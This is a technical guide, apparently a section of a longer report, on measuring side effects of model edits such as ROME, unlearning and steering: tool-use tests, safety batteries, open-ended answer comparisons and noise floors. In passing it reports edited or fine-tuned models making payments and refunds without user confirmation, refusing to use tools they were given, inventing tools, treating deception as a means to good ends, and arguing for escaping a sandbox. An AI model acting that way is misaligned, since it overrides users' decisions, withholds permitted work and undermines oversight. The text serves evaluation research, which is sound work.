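| Unedited model only | Unedited model only | The edit, which a single prompt would have revealed |
| Both models | Unedited model only | The edit, but only in the course of a conversation |
| Both models | Neither model | The length or subject of the conversation |

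Some conversations should be about the Louvre and others about something unrelated, because mentioning an edited fact can cause other errors, as CounterFact+ showed. As with long answers, each conversation needs several runs.

Testers should count failures by conversation, not by reply, because 20 replies from one loop are not 20 separate failures. They should record how many conversations contained at least one failure and the turn at which the first one occurred. If every conversation broke down at turn 15 of 20, a count of replies would still show 70% as good.

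## Testing tool use

Many deployed models can search the web, query databases, send emails or place orders by using tools, which are functions in outside software. The model receives a list of the tools' names, descriptions and parameters. To use a tool, it writes a call in a fixed format, typically the tool's name and arguments between an opening and a closing marker. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes another call or an answer. A model that works this way is called an agent.

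A small change in a model's output can do more harm in a tool call than in prose. If an edited model writes "Saturday" instead of "Sunday" in a chat, the user can correct it, but if it makes the same mistake when calling a booking tool, it buys a ticket for the wrong day.

### What can go wrong and how to score it

| Step | Example of a failure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call | Guessing today's opening hours instead of searching | Call rate, separately for requests that need a tool and requests that don't |
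| Choosing the tool | Searching the web for an order held in the shop's database | Share of calls that go to the expected tool |
| Writing the arguments | Looking for hotels in the wrong city | Match with a reference call, and a check of the format |
| Using the result | Ignoring the result, or believing an outdated page | Final answers with and without the tool |
| Stopping | Paying twice, or returning an empty answer | Repeated calls, unfinished calls and empty answers |

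The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, mainly covers the first three rows. It compares the structure of each call with a reference. As *TinyLLM* (2025) describes, some questions offer a single function, while others require the model to choose among two to four functions or make several calls. In one category, no function fits, so the model should decline to call any.

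*With Tools or Because of Tools* (2026) scores the use of tool results by comparing each answer that followed a tool call with the answer from a run without tools. The tool may have corrected a wrong answer, made a right one wrong, or left its correctness unchanged. In the paper's tests, most calls came on questions that the model answered correctly without tools. On questions like these, an edited model could stop calling tools and lose almost no accuracy.

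When a tool changes something, the state it leaves behind matters more than the model's answer. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label each tool by its effect, such as reading data or making an irreversible change. A program then replays the calls and checks, without a judge, that the model asked before each irreversible action, read the data before changing it, and didn't repeat an action such as sending an email. The paper also describes AppWorld, a benchmark of nine simulated apps whose tests check the final database for unintended changes.

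Broken formatting can produce misleading scores. Kovalenko and Redchych found that BFCL's software could not recognise a call in any answer from a small model, Phi-4-mini, which mostly wrote prose or code. The model scored 0% on questions that needed a call, but 100% on those where it should decline, because the software counts any answer without a recognisable call as a correct refusal. An edit that damaged the call format would appear to make a model better at declining. With a more lenient parser, the model scored 24.7% on the main single-turn questions and 87.5% on declining. Testers should report both strict and lenient scores, since a real system may not be able to run the malformed calls.

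### Half the calls, a tiny average divergence

Suppose the unedited model searches with probability 0.97 in response to a question, and the edited model with probability 0.485. The choice happens at one token, where the model either opens a call or begins an answer in words. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence there, with the unedited model first, is

$$0.97\,\ln\frac{0.97}{0.485}+0.03\,\ln\frac{0.03}{0.515}\approx 0.59\ \text{nats}$$

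A tester who compares the models at exactly that token will see a large difference. But if the response has 200 tokens and the models agree on all the others, the average difference is only about 0.003 nats per token. If the model writes some reasoning before it decides, a comparison just after the prompt won't show the difference.

Checking only the top prediction could miss the change, even at the token that decides whether the model calls the tool. The remaining 0.515 of the probability may be spread over "The", "I", "It" and other openings, which would leave the call marker as the most likely token. The edited model would then still call the tool every time if it always chose the most likely token, but only about half the time if it sampled.

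The size of the divergence also doesn't show whether a change affected a tool call, since harmless rewording can produce a similar value. Counting tool calls distinguishes the two cases.

### Unlearned models with memory and search

*Can Agents Truly Forget* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUBench, a benchmark that tests unlearned models as agents. It uses TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. The researchers took versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B trained on all 200 authors and made each model unlearn ten of them with Gradient Difference, NPO or the method that uses KL divergence to protect the retain set (called KL below). They then asked 200 questions about the forgotten authors and 3,800 about the rest.

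The edited models answered in four conditions: alone, with relevant records from a memory store added to the prompt, with a tool for searching a fixed set of local web pages, and with both memory and search. The score is token F1, which is twice the number of words shared with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both answers. Unlike the ROUGE recall used for many retain sets, it penalises extra words. Each cell gives the retain score, then the forget score:

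| Model and method | Alone | Memory | Search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unedited | 50.2 / 49.8 | – | – | – |
| Llama, Gradient Difference | 48.7 / 43.5 | 69.7 / 44.7 | 24.8 / 16.4 | 26.1 / 18.8 |
| Llama, KL | 50.4 / 47.9 | 71.2 / 45.9 | 24.8 / 16.9 | 28.5 / 19.1 |
| Llama, NPO | 34.4 / 27.0 | 46.9 / 32.1 | 15.2 / 14.5 | 23.3 / 15.8 |
| Qwen, unedited | 43.4 / 43.6 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, Gradient Difference | 32.0 / 20.9 | 52.6 / 22.0 | 5.3 / 4.1 | 45.3 / 14.5 |
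| Qwen, KL | 19.1 / 16.8 | 48.8 / 30.1 | 18.7 / 14.9 | 63.0 / 36.9 |
| Qwen, NPO | 24.7 / 21.9 | 51.6 / 27.5 | 15.1 / 10.7 | 52.8 / 18.3 |

Every retain score rose with memory and fell with search alone. With search alone, the Llama model edited with NPO used the tool on 48.5% of the retain questions, compared with 97.4% for Gradient Difference and 97.8% for KL.

The Qwen models often gave empty answers. With search, the Gradient Difference model did so on 58.0% of the forget questions and 52.9% of the retain questions. Without a count of the empty answers, its forget score of 4.1 would look like excellent forgetting.

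When the Qwen models worked alone, Gradient Difference scored best on retain questions and KL worst. In the complete agent, this ranking reversed. KL also went from the lowest forget score to the highest. In the agent, the models that searched less ranked higher on retain questions. KL used the tool on 0.1% of these questions, NPO on 11.7% and Gradient Difference on 21.6%.

The KL result is odd because that model almost never searched in the complete agent, yet it scored 63.0 there, compared with 48.8 with memory alone. Search results can't account for the 14 extra points, so the likely cause is the tool description in the prompt or some other difference between the two set-ups.

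### How much of the drop comes from unlearning

AUBench can't show how much unlearning damaged tool use, because Lin and colleagues never ran the unedited models with search. They describe a reference agent trained without the forgotten authors but report no scores for it.

For example, the KL version of Llama without search answered the retain questions as well as the unedited model (50.4 against 50.2), and it had hardly forgotten anything either. With search, its score fell to 24.8. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model's altered knowledge conflicted with the search results, but this model's knowledge had barely changed. The unedited model might well have dropped just as far. In another case, a Qwen model with search answered a question about the author Raven Marais by describing a different author, Simon Makoni. The search tool, the model or the edit could have caused that error.

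The forget scores with search are also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues count records for all 200 authors in the search pages, but they write in a figure caption that the pages contain nothing about the forgotten authors.

Differences between the methods are stronger evidence, because the three Llama models had the same tools, prompts and questions. With 3,800 questions, a gap of 49 percentage points in the call rate is too large to be due to chance. NPO very probably made Llama search less, although the researchers tested only one model per method. A test without tools would have shown that this model was damaged, since its retain score had fallen to 34.4, but not that it skipped half of its searches.

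Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, did run the unedited models with tools. They used NPO to unlearn facts about famous people or the Harry Potter books, then gave the models web search and local databases. These are the scores on related knowledge that the models should have kept:

| Model and subject | Unedited, alone | Unedited, tools | Edited, alone | Edited, tools |
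|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, people | 52.7 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, people | 59.1 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, people | 69.5 | 79.3 | 45.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, books | 53.4 | 67.8 | 47.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 25.4 | 43.9 | 25.4 | 44.1 |

Tools raised every score. For Qwen3-4B on the books, they added 9.7 points after unlearning but 14.4 points for the unedited model, so the gap between the unlearned and unedited models grew from 6.4 points to 11.1. For Qwen3-8B, tools narrowed the gap, which hid a loss of 24.4 points in what the model knew.

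Both studies tested Qwen3-8B edited with NPO. Tools raised its retain score by 36 points here, while AUBench's search tool lowered it by 10. The questions and scoring differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the drop in AUBench came from the benchmark's set-up.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B in the agent software with its tools switched off. On questions about the people to be forgotten, the unedited model scored 57.7 on its own, 62.2 in the software without tools and 74.6 in the software with tools. About a quarter of the increase therefore did not come from the tools.

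A set-up can break tool calling even in an unedited model. Moonshot AI's own service for its Kimi K2 model completed 1,286 test calls without a format error. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the first attempt to run the same model on vLLM, a program for serving models, gave "broken" results. Both models in a comparison therefore need the same serving software, prompt template and call reader.

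Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a Moonshot test that includes an F1 score for how closely two deployments match in which requests they call tools on. A tester could use this score to compare an edited model with the unedited one. If the edited model makes half of the original calls and no new ones, its F1 is 0.67. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark for a deployment, but that is too lenient for an edit, because a model could drop 42% of the original calls, add no new ones, and still pass.

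### Function calling before and after a change

Few studies measure function calling before and after changing a model, and most of those concern fine-tuning. No one seems to have published BFCL scores from before and after ROME or MEMIT edits.

For fact edits, the closest evidence on tool use comes from a test of how models use retrieved documents. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked about other facts while supplying a correct passage, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after a gentle form of fine-tuning and to 45.4% after MEMIT. The fine-tuned model's MMLU score did not change.

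Anand replayed the same passages to every model, so the search engine can't explain the drop. A separate test measured how well the model's confidence identified its correct choices between memory and a document. The average error rose by 0.107 after the fine-tuning and by 0.005 after random weight changes of the same size. However, the fine-tuned model's perplexity had tripled, so the fine-tuning had also harmed it in other ways. Real searches also rarely return three conflicting passages every time. Because the software supplied the passages, the test didn't measure whether an edited model would search at all.

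Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report in *PRISM* that steering changed BFCL scores by between −2.84 and +1.20 points, even where other aspects of the models' tool use changed greatly. The scores stayed stable partly because the researchers had already rejected any steering strength that lowered the score by more than five points on a separate set of BFCL questions.

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the number of tool calls. On questions that needed current information, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards fewer calls reduced the average from 2.05 to 1.50, and accuracy fell from 56% to 45%. Steering it towards more calls raised the average to 3.87, and accuracy fell to 44%. It is suspicious that accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. The steered models apparently had a different prompt from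 the baseline, so this study may lack the same control as AUBench.

Some fine-tuning results are reassuring. In *ProCredit* (2026), reinforcement learning on AppWorld changed two models' BFCL scores by less than two points. That is close to the variation between repeated runs. When *PROOF-Gen* (2026) repeated BFCL's multi-turn test three times on the same models, the scores varied by up to 1.6 points.

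But a model can develop a serious side effect even when its BFCL score holds steady or rises. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before calling tools. Its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn questions rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But when given requests that needed a tool and no tools to use, the model invented one in 90.2% of responses, up from 34.8% before training. Training on mathematics alone also raised this rate.

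Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on tool-use examples. Its success on their own office tasks rose from 53% to 99%, but its score on BFCL's main single-turn questions fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The fine-tuned model answered 374 of 400 simple requests without calling a tool, often replying that it had no access to the tool it had just been given. The public part of the training data contained hundreds of refusals with similar wording.

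A later version of the training data fixed this and gave the model a BFCL average of 70.0, slightly above the original model's 68.7. But in a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools, the model trained on that version paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 64 times in 547 tasks, compared with seven times for the original model. No other version tested did so as often.

### A minimal test

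Both models should run the same requests in four conditions:

| Condition | What a difference between the models can reveal |
|---|---|
| No tools | Damage to the model's own knowledge |
| Agent software with its tools switched off | Damage that appears with the agent's prompt and format |
| The same call and result already in the context | Damage to the use of results |
| Tools on, with the model in control | Damage at any step, including calling and stopping |

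The tester can then subtract the effect that tools have on the unedited model. With $E$ and $U$ as the edited and unedited models' scores, the extra effect of the edit when tools are available is

$$(E_{\text{tools}}-E_{\text{none}})-(U_{\text{tools}}-U_{\text{none}})$$

For Qwen3-4B on the Harry Potter books, this is 9.7 − 14.4 = −4.7 points. For the KL version of Llama in AUBench, it could be almost nothing if search would have lowered the unedited model's score to 24.8, or a loss of 25.6 points if search would have left that score at 50.2.

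A reasonable start is 200 requests that need a tool, 100 requests for which none of the offered tools is suitable, and 50 multi-step tasks in a simulated environment. Some of the 100 should include a tool that looks nearly right, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. Some of the multi-step tasks should involve payments or deletions. The 200 requests are enough to detect a fall in the tool-call rate from 97% to 90%, but not from 97% to 95%.

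The tester should sort the requests the same way as other prompts. After the edit that moves the Louvre to London, a search for London hotels near the Louvre is a consequence of the edit, while a search for London hotels near the Eiffel Tower is a side effect. If a search result gives the Louvre's location as Paris, there may be no agreed right answer, so the tester should leave that request out of the score. Unlearning may be meant to reduce searches for the forgotten material, so the tester should count calls separately for forget and retain questions.

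For each request, the tester should save the whole transcript and record every step in the earlier table of failures, because a final score can't show where an error began. Repeating the run with the unedited model gives the noise floor. If the tester has time for only one control, it should be the unedited model with its tools on.

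## Searching for changes nobody predicted

All the tests described so far start from a guess about what might go wrong. A tester checking the Louvre edit will ask about the Eiffel Tower, and perhaps about London hotels, but probably won't check whether the model's answers on political topics have changed or whether it now replies with questionnaires. To find changes like these, a tester can run a wide range of existing tests, use another model to describe how the original and edited models' answers differ, or measure changes inside the network.

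### A battery of safety tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, assembled a battery of 18 datasets for testing steering. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to hallucinate less, to show less social bias, or to refuse fewer harmful requests (a test of how fragile the models' safeguards are). Then they scored each steered model on everything it was not being steered towards. Their summary of the side effects, which they call entanglement, is

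$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2}$$

where $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target and $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Because of the squaring, an improvement counts as much as a loss, and big changes dominate. If one of nine datasets moves by 30 percentage points and the others stay put, the entanglement is 10%.

Entanglement was highest for moral and political judgement and for social behaviours such as sycophancy and prolonging a conversation. In these areas it exceeded 10% on Llama and reached about 5% on the other two models. It stayed below 2% on reasoning. Many testers check steering vectors with a reasoning benchmark, which here would have covered the area that changed least.

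Some of the changes would have been very hard to guess because they had no obvious connection to the intended one. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's agreement with political statements to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the models, these shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right.

### A filter at one position

The same study tests whether filtering with a next-token comparison limits side effects. For each steering method, the researchers tried many combinations of layer and strength and kept the one that best achieved the goal. By default, they first discarded any combination whose average KL divergence from the unsteered model exceeded 0.1 nats at the last token of ordinary, harmless instructions. They then repeated the search without this filter.

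Without the filter, steering had a stronger effect on hallucination and refusal, but entanglement often more than doubled. So the filter does help, though it is less clear why. Removing it lets the search pick stronger steering, which usually has larger side effects, so a plain cap on strength might have worked just as well. Separating the two explanations would require comparing filtered and unfiltered settings that achieve the goal equally well, which Siu and colleagues did not do.

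A third version dropped the filter and steered only on prompts that resembled the intended kind. In the refusal tests, it had about the same intended effect as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It did poorly on social bias because those prompts looked so much like ordinary instructions that the steering switched on too often. Side effects evidently depend on when a vector acts as well as on how much it changes the model's prediction of the first token.

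The filter also permits a lot of change. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.1 nats allows the probability of any set of first tokens to move by up to 22 percentage points on average. The entanglement of more than 10% on Llama occurred with the filter on. The check takes so little compute that it is still worth running when comparing hundreds of candidate settings, but a vector that passes it still needs the full battery of tests.

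### Steering and prompting

A battery of tests can also show whether another kind of change would have achieved the same result with less harm to the model. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of making two Gemma-2 models bring a given concept into their answers. Most were steering methods, but others included fine-tuning and adding an instruction to the prompt. The researchers measured 11 possible side effects, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals, and averaged the losses with equal weight.

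Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than the better of the two prompting methods, but all of those also caused more damage on this average. One of them, A-PSR, learns a vector and varies its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 on the 9-billion-parameter model, with an average loss of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the full range of each measure. A developer who needs a stronger effect than prompting can produce may accept that loss.

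An average loss of 0.12 could mean that all 11 measures fell by 12 percentage points, or that two fell by 66 and the rest did not move. Gains on one measure also cancel losses on another in the average, whereas *SteeringSafety* counts both as change. The two summaries can therefore conflict for the same model, so a tester should read the separate scores first.

The researchers also repeated part of the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using vectors and settings chosen in English. These are some of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model. Every figure is a change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2, with the English result first and the average for the other languages second:

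| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The last method works much like CAA. Its intended effect was the same in every language, but its side effects more than doubled outside English. Of the 13 methods in the full comparison, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English. Confirming that a vector still has its intended effect in Korean therefore reveals almost nothing about its side effects there.

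Forcing a concept into an unrelated answer inevitably makes the answer somewhat less relevant. But prompting got most of the effect with much less loss of relevance, so most of the loss isn't a necessary result of including the concept.

### Scoring 67 behaviours at once

Adding a separate dataset for each behaviour is a slow way to widen a set of tests. Ong and colleagues instead had one judge model score every answer for 67 behaviours, from empathy and thoroughness to caution about changing code. They used 96 prompts in six groups, including coding requests, upset customers and borderline-harmful questions. For each steering vector, they generated answers at five strengths, four times each, and fitted a line relating each behaviour's score to the strength. The slope, averaged over prompts, measures the side effect that steering one behaviour has on another.

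They used only strengths at which the text stayed coherent, so these are changes in readable answers:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that could be steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a detectable side effect (%) | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size (points on a four-point scale) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects larger than half a point (%) | 7 | 23 | 22 |

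These sizes measure the change from the strongest steering away from a behaviour to the strongest steering towards it. The typical change from the unsteered model is only about half as large. A few changes were big. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to explain policies more clearly raised its score for taking the initiative by 1.09 points over the full range.

Although there are thirty side effects per vector, a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors make the model either more expansive, with more examples and explanation, or more terse, and dozens of scores move together as a result. Roughly half of the detectable side effects stay largely the same when this pattern is removed. In the two Gemma models, the effects on safety-related behaviours mostly fall outside this pattern.

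There is some reason to doubt the scores. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, starting from a language model's draft ratings. Only four behaviours, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent, met the preset standard for agreement between the judge's ranking and these ratings. For many of the others, a "side effect" may be a change in something that affects the judge's score but that a person would call by another name.

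Measuring all this took about 128,000 steered answers per model, so the researchers also tried to forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered text. They fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts a model's activations a few layers further on, and a probe $r_j$ that reads behaviour $j$ from those later activations. For a steering vector $v_i$, the forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle Wv_i,\;r_j\rangle$$

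A positive value predicts that steering behaviour $i$ will strengthen behaviour $j$. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right for 68% to 78%, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Comparing the directions of the two behaviours' steering vectors was right for 66% to 75% of the tenth that this method predicted to be largest, and the difference between the two methods could be chance. The forecast has one clear advantage in that it needs no steering vector for the behaviour at risk.

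The forecast is worse at finding the largest effects. When it picked five behaviours to check, 25–34% of its picks were among the largest tenth of side effects. Picking the five behaviours that had moved most under other steering vectors raised this to 42–54%. So a team that steers the same model repeatedly should keep its old results and start by checking the behaviours that moved most before.

### Comparing answers without a checklist

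Even a list of 67 behaviours includes only those that somebody thought to write down. Pope and colleagues, whose ten ROME edits left yes-or-no token scores almost unchanged, use a method that builds its list from the models' answers. The method has six steps.

1. Group the prompts by subject. One collection, of statements about personality and values, came already sorted into 135 groups. The researchers sorted two others by similarity: 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (15 groups) and 23,679 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia (50 groups).
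2. Have both models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
3. Split each group by prompt, so that no prompt used to propose a difference is also used to test it.
4. Show a strong language model 20 answers from each model and ask for a short description of how their content differs.
5. Give a second language model the description and one held-out answer, without saying which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits each side. For the ROME edits, it did this for 200 answers per description.
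6. Keep the descriptions whose scores separate the two models better than chance would, after allowing for the number of descriptions tested.

The last step matters because 135 tests at the usual 5% level would produce almost seven false alarms even if the models were identical. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

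$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\times 0.05$$

Every description up to that point passes. With 135 descriptions, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00037 to pass if no others do, while the 41st smallest only has to be below 0.015. The procedure is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the descriptions that pass, or about two in 41.

A third model call then groups the surviving descriptions into themes. For the ROME edits, the process cost about ten cents per description in API fees, or roughly $20 for all three collections, plus the computing time to generate the answers.

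These are the averages over three runs. "Reasoning training" means a Llama model that had learned from another model's step-by-step solutions, which the researchers included as an example of a large change:

| Change and prompts | Proposed | Held up | AUC, same group | AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, personality | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning training, sentence openings | 50 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
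| Ten ROME edits, personality | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Ten ROME edits, sentence openings | 50 | 37 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Ten ROME edits, misconceptions | 15 | 13 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter, personality | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning Harry Potter, sentence openings | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter, misconceptions | 15 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The drift towards Albania and the USSR came mostly from the sentence openings and the misconception questions. Only four of the descriptions from personality prompts support it. In the clearest case, the unedited model completed sentences about actors with their film and television roles, while the edited model described the actors as exiles, prisoners and human-rights campaigners. One edit had changed a man's place of death to Tirana, and another had changed a different man's to Tajikistan. On the personality prompts,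 the most common change was that the edited model replied with rating scales and answer keys, possibly because of the question format of the edits.

The usual locality score for the ten edits averaged 0.80. From that score, a tester could have seen that the model's outputs had shifted, but not that they had shifted to Albania.

It is worth running both the one-token and open comparisons, because their results barely track each other. After the reasoning training, the probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements rose by only 0.04, yet the judge could tell the two models' answers apart with an AUC of 0.90, because the trained model now analysed the statements step by step. After unlearning, agreement with utilitarian statements fell by 0.09, but no description of that group's answers held up.

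### What the open comparison misses

The evidence that this method works comes mainly from tests in which the researchers gave the model a persona through a hidden instruction. Such an instruction affects nearly every answer, while a weight edit may change answers on only a few subjects. Nobody has planted a known side effect by editing weights and checked whether the method finds it.

Even for the planted personas, detection depended heavily on the prompts. On average, 88% of the other prompt groups revealed a persona that wanted to influence the world, but only 10% revealed one that opposed LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to play it. Personas that supported gun rights or were atheist tended to appear only when the prompt was related to the subject. The unlearning result also depended on the prompts, since a tester who had used only personality prompts would have reported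 no side effects.

This search will usually miss rare failures. If an edited model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 answers shown to the proposing model is dangerous. Even if the proposing model suggests the right description, the test uses only about 100 answers from each model, and one bad answer in 100 is too few to establish a difference. If the unedited model never fails in this way, about 11 of the edited model's 100 answers would have to be bad to meet the strictest threshold, even with a perfect judge.

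The answers were also single replies of at most 112 tokens, so the comparison could not detect problems that appear later in an answer, over several turns or in a tool call. In principle, the method could compare whole conversations.

A description can also pass when parts of it are false, because descriptions tend to bundle several differences and the judge may be relying on just one. The researchers did not test the themes separately either. This matters most for the alarming ones. The descriptions in which the edited model treats deception as a means to good ends, or argues for escaping its sandbox, had AUCs of about 0.58, and the sandbox description did no better than chance on other groups of prompts. It would be unreasonable to announce such a result without investigating it further.

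The number of descriptions that pass depends on which model is the judge. Across the three collections, about 88 descriptions of the ROME edits passed with the original judge, 42 with a Gemini model and 50 with GPT-5-nano. For unlearning, the totals were 10, 1 and 2. The other judges may be worse at detecting faint differences, but the evidence that unlearning Harry Potter made other completions vaguer comes largely from one judge's ratings.

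The paper reports no comparison of the unedited model with itself. Running the method on two sets of answers from the same model would take no more work than an ordinary run. If the statistics work as intended, at least 19 such runs in 20 should produce no surviving descriptions.

When a description survives, the tester should turn it into a narrower test with new prompts. For the Albanian drift, a short program could count how often each model mentions Albania, Belarus or the USSR in a few thousand answers on unrelated topics. This test needs no judge and can be added to the fixed battery for the next edit.

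### Changes inside the network

Measuring the network itself seems to offer a way round the choice of questions. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried this on 12 unlearning methods. Their main measure estimates how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its weights. For a set of texts $C$, the sensitivity of weight $\theta_i$ is

$$F_i(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

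where $L(x)$ is the model's loss on text $x$, the negative log-probability that it gives to the text. The reported figure is the size of the change in the whole list of sensitivities, as a percentage of its original size. If a network had two weights with sensitivities of 3 and 4, and unlearning changed them to 3 and 3, the change would be 1/5, or 20%.

They calculated this on the material to forget, on nearby subjects that the model should keep, and on general text. A well-aimed edit ought to change the sensitivities most on the material to forget. For comparison, they measured the relative loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same subjects. These are the results for five methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B, with hazardous biology and computer security as the material to forget. The last column gives the factor by which perplexity rose on nearby text:

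| Method | Sensitivity change, forget / nearby (%) | Accuracy loss, forget / nearby (%) | Perplexity, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1 / 6.0 | 48.4 / 27.9 | $10^{2}$ |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4 / 6.6 | 53.9 / 49.2 | $10^{5}$ |
| NPO | 6.1 / 12.2 | 29.4 / 16.4 | $10^{30}$ |
| SimNPO | 6.6 / 11.6 | 32.0 / 22.9 | $10^{29}$ |
| DPO | 7.6 / 17.8 | 9.3 / 6.6 | $10^{28}$ |

For every method except RMU, the two measures give opposite results. The question results suggest that forgetting affected its target more than the neighbouring subjects, while the sensitivities suggest the reverse. Across all 12 methods, the correlation between the two gaps was close to zero (−0.13).

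Some of this disagreement may be noise. For three of the four conflicting methods, the margins of error on the two sensitivity figures overlap. They don't overlap for DPO, but its accuracy losses differ by less than three percentage points.

Ataee and Triantafillou do not settle which measure is right. The parts of the network that handle the neighbouring subjects may have changed in a way that never affects an answer, or the questions may have missed real damage. Nobody knows where a language model stores a given piece of knowledge, so there is nothing to check the internal measure against.

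The perplexity column suggests that the accuracy test quite likely missed damage, at least for DPO. Perplexity on nearby text rose by a factor of $10^{28}$, which means that the model's average log-probability per token fell by about 64 nats, so it now assigns almost no probability to ordinary sentences about biology. The 6.6% loss of accuracy on lettered options barely reflects that change. But perplexity rose even more on the material to forget, by a factor of $10^{31}$, so it doesn't support the claim that the neighbouring subjects were damaged more. Testing written answers about those subjects would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

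There is some evidence that the internal measure is useful for predicting whether forgetting lasts. When the researchers briefly retrained 11 of the edited models, those with larger sensitivity changes on the forgotten material tended to recover more of it (a rank correlation of 0.65). However, three of the 11 had barely changed and had nothing to recover, which accounts for part of the pattern. The result also doesn't show whether the measure predicts side effects.

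A small internal change is no easier to interpret. Most methods hardly changed the sensitivities on TOFU's fictitious authors. They may have cleanly removed the effects of a small amount of recent training, or they may have removed nothing, and only checking the model's answers can distinguish the two.

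## Setting a tolerance and deciding whether an edit passes

A tester compares scores for many behaviours before and after an edit to decide whether the edit is acceptable. The tester must first measure how much the scores move when nothing has changed, then set a tolerance for each behaviour, choose the edit on one set of data, freeze it, and test it on another set, in that order. Much of the evidence about these steps comes from work on compressing models or rewriting prompts, but the same statistics apply to edits.

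### Measuring the noise floor

A model that always picks its most likely token can still give different answers to the same question, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the serving software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The noise can be much larger for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one such model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across 12 hardware and batch settings.

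Random sampling adds more noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) collected two answers from the same Qwen model to each of 220 prompts, and a judge model rated them from 1 to 7. The average ratings of the two sets differed by 0.05 points, but the differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94. On 9 of 40 hard mathematics and coding problems, the model was right one time and wrong the other.

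A tester may score only the questions that the unedited model got right. If the tester uses the same run to pick the questions and set the baseline, the baseline is 100% by construction, and even an unchanged model will seem to get worse when it answers again, because its answers vary between runs. The tester should pick the questions from one run of the unedited model and use two further runs for the comparison and the noise floor.

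Both models should also run on the same server. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether models decline resources and powers that their task doesn't require. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and moving the unmodified model to another server could shift its score by about as much.

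### Setting the tolerances

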